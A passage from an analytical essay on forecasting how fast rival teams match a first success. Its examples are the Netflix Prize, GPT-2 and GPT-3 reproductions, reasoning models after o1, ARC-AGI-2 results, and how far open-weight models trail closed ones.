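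Under the contest's rules, everyone else then had 30 days to do better. Many of the remaining leaders merged into a team called The Ensemble, which passed 10% with about a day left. Netflix says the winning entry, from BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, arrived 24 minutes before the contest closed. The Ensemble submitted its last entry 20 minutes later, according to Gizmodo. Both had an error of 0.8567 on the final test, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted first.

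The 20 minutes between the two entries don't measure how close the teams were in their research, because both teams submitted just before a deadline. The 29 days between their first scores above 10% are a better measure of the follow-on lag. The rules affected that gap too, since nobody had a reason to continue after the thirtieth day. The Ensemble also formed in response to the first success, so it was not an independent competitor.

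Merging, like averaging forecasts, works because some of the errors cancel out. Two teams that had each improved on Netflix's software by 9.44% could have reached 10% by averaging their predictions, if the correlation between their errors was below about 0.975. Chris Volinsky, one of BellKor's leaders, said blending "only works well if you combine models that approach the problem differently" (New York Times, quoted by White).

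The formula for independent teams leaves out this gain because it assumes that the field does only as well as its best member. It can even move a forecast in the wrong direction. If three independent teams each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%. If they merge and the forecaster gives the new team 10%, the forecast falls to 10%, although the merger may have made success much more likely. The merger raises the field's chance only if the new team's chance exceeds 27%. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the new team's chance separately and allow for mergers that haven't happened yet.

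Rivals may also hold back results that would make a merger or a sudden jump less surprising. Bell, Bennett and colleagues (2009) recall in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* that BellKor had been saving its best entry when the teams in fifth and sixth place merged and jumped to second. The best score on the public scoreboard was therefore lower than what the leading team could already achieve. BellKor then submitted that entry, but its two remaining serious rivals joined forces and tied with it.

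### Reproducing GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2 and GPT-3 were early large language models from OpenAI. Other teams didn't need to discover a new method to match them, so the delays before they did mostly show how long they took to decide to build such a model and get the money, staff and computing power.

| Later event | Time since the original's announcement |
|---|---|
| **After GPT-2, February 2019** | |
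| University of Washington and the Allen Institute reveal Grover, a similar model | 3 months |
| The chip company NVIDIA trains a version more than five times as large | 6 months |
| Students at Brown University publish a model of the same size | 6 months |
| OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 | 9 months |
| **After GPT-3, May 2020** | |
| DeepMind trains Gopher, a better model | 7 months |
| DeepMind publishes its paper on Gopher | 19 months |
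| Meta releases OPT-175B, a deliberate copy | 23 months |

OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to write fake news or spam. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Most had not announced it, so a forecaster who relied on publications would have counted too few teams. OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes a student at the Technical University of Munich who planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

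The Brown version shows how easy the original was to reproduce. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say that two master's students with no experience in language modeling reproduced many of its results. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. They adapted Grover's code and kept most of its settings, so they depended on another follower as well as on OpenAI's paper. They had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its training text, and nobody at OpenAI answered their questions.

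The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, estimated that OpenAI's own training run had cost about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a slightly better model for about $73. A goal that only a few companies can afford when the first team reaches it may therefore be affordable for thousands of people a few years later.

The main source on GPT-3 is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier. He estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, or $49 million and $6 million with failed runs and preliminary experiments included. Newer chips explain much of the saving, and published advice and free software also helped. Besides the OPT-175B team, Cottier knew of only one group that had deliberately tried to copy GPT-3, the volunteer collective EleutherAI, and it hadn't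 succeeded.

The lag depends heavily on which event the forecaster counts. DeepMind had a better model after seven months, but the public didn't learn of it for another year. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by about four months and DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by about nine. Without those delays, the papers would have appeared about 14 months apart instead of 19.

Cottier thinks Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but did not know how useful it would be or how predictably larger models improve. They learned this from GPT-3, which supports the view that other teams followed because they learned from the first success. Smaller teams mainly lacked computing power and expertise, so knowing that GPT-3 worked was not enough.

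Cottier also doubts that another team was about to make the same discovery. If OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its earlier paper on how models improve with size, he estimates that someone else would have taken about six months to discover one or the other, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. But six months is a short lag without any example to follow, which suggests that rivals weren't far behind. The estimate isn't directly comparable with Gopher's seven months, because a team that had discovered only how models improve with size would still have had to train a model like GPT-3.

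### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. The company published charts showing that the model did better with more training and more time to think, but kept the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

| Model | Developer | Release | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 20, 2024 | 10 |
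| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 28, 2024 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 19, 2024 | 14 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 19 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | January 20, 2025 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | 24 |

Companies that adopted the method early did not necessarily match o1. Several of their models were previews, and a forecast of when a second company will have a reasoning model will give an earlier date than a forecast of when that company will equal the first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, just below the 142.8 of the full o1, which had come out in December.

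Some of the groundwork came before o1. In February 2024, DeepSeek published the training algorithm it later used for R1. It built R1 by further training a general model it had already finished. Laboratories with a strong general model could add reasoning without starting again, which helps explain why so many followed within months. DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar methods on the same day, so neither could have copied the other's paper.

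But all these teams knew about o1, and they may have had more warning than the table shows. Reuters had reported in November 2023 that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have trained on answers from OpenAI's models, while DeepSeek's researchers later said that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. The lag was probably short both because strong general models had put the goal within reach of several companies and because those companies learned from o1 which experiment was worth paying for.

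### Two results on ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In February 2026, Google and the independent researcher Johan Land passed 70% within days of each other.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026), dated February 3, reports a score of 72.9%. On February 12, Google announced that an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, verified both scores. With 120 puzzles, the 95% margin of error on Land's score is about eight percentage points, so luck could have put it above 70%.

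Land built his system from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 rather than training his own model. The best versions of those two models scored about 54% each. The system produces up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle, some by reasoning in words, some from images and some by writing programs. Three AI judges then compare the reasoning behind all the candidates and choose two final answers. Land designed the system so that the judges could pick a correct answer even if only a minority of the candidates had reached it. On the public puzzles, the judges solved seven more test cases than a majority vote would have.

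Land's work added almost 19 percentage points, and the test cost only about $4,700 to run, at $38.99 a puzzle. But he could not have succeeded without the laboratories' models. He developed the approach on earlier models during the fall of 2025 and assembled the final version in December, after the new models came out.

Google can't have followed Land's example either, because nine days is too short to develop and test a new model. The most likely explanation is that the models released in late 2025 were good enough to reach 70% either with more computing power inside Google or with a clever combination outside it.

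A forecaster who counts Land and Google as two independent teams will overestimate the field's chance of success. Suppose an outsider needs Google's next model, which has a 50% chance of being good enough to build on. Google and the outsider each have a 60% chance of reaching the goal if it is, and no chance otherwise. Each has a 30% chance overall, so the formula for independent teams gives a 51% chance that at least one succeeds, but the correct figure is 42%. The outsider still adds 12 percentage points to Google's 30%, and may well finish first.

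### How far open-weight models trail

Recent measurements of how quickly AI capabilities spread mostly compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index since January 2026. The average was three months in its earlier analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

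To get the four-month figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day up to May 28, 2026, and found the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. This method treats close scores as ties. Requiring the open model to score higher would raise the average to six months. The open models were also eight points behind on average, a gain that would take closed models about seven months at the current trend of 14 points a year.

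yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found a similar lag for one model using a different index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, but at 51 points it was nine points behind Claude Fable 5, the leading closed model at the time.

The lag between the leading companies, which these figures don't measure, is often shorter. Between February 5 and February 19, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a closed model that scored between 155.3 and 156.6 on Epoch AI's index. A second company will therefore probably have a capability before anyone can download a model that has it.

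An average lag also hides differences between capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The differences were larger for older models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but the first really capable open reasoning model came four months after o1-preview.

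Part of the reason is that capabilities have different requirements. A new training method can spread quickly if many laboratories already have a suitable model, but laboratories can't match a capability that needs a much larger computer until they can afford one. A company that has caught up in hacking can also choose not to release its model's weights. Developers of open-weight models may concentrate on well-known public tests. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, so its average lag may be too low for tasks that nobody has practiced for.

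The lag would vary even if every capability spread in the same way, because new models come out at intervals. Suppose an open-weight model comes out every four months and matches the closed models of two months earlier. A capability that appears just in time for the next open model reaches open models two months later, but one that just misses it takes six months. The average lag is four months.

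The time a company keeps a model private adds to the lag. If it uses a model internally for three months before release and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the company has had the capability for seven months before anyone can download an equivalent. For a forecast about hacking, the cybersecurity lag is a better starting point than the overall average. If a closed model comes out in January 2027, an open-weight model should match its hacking skill around July or August rather than May, provided the open-weight model's developers are willing to release it.
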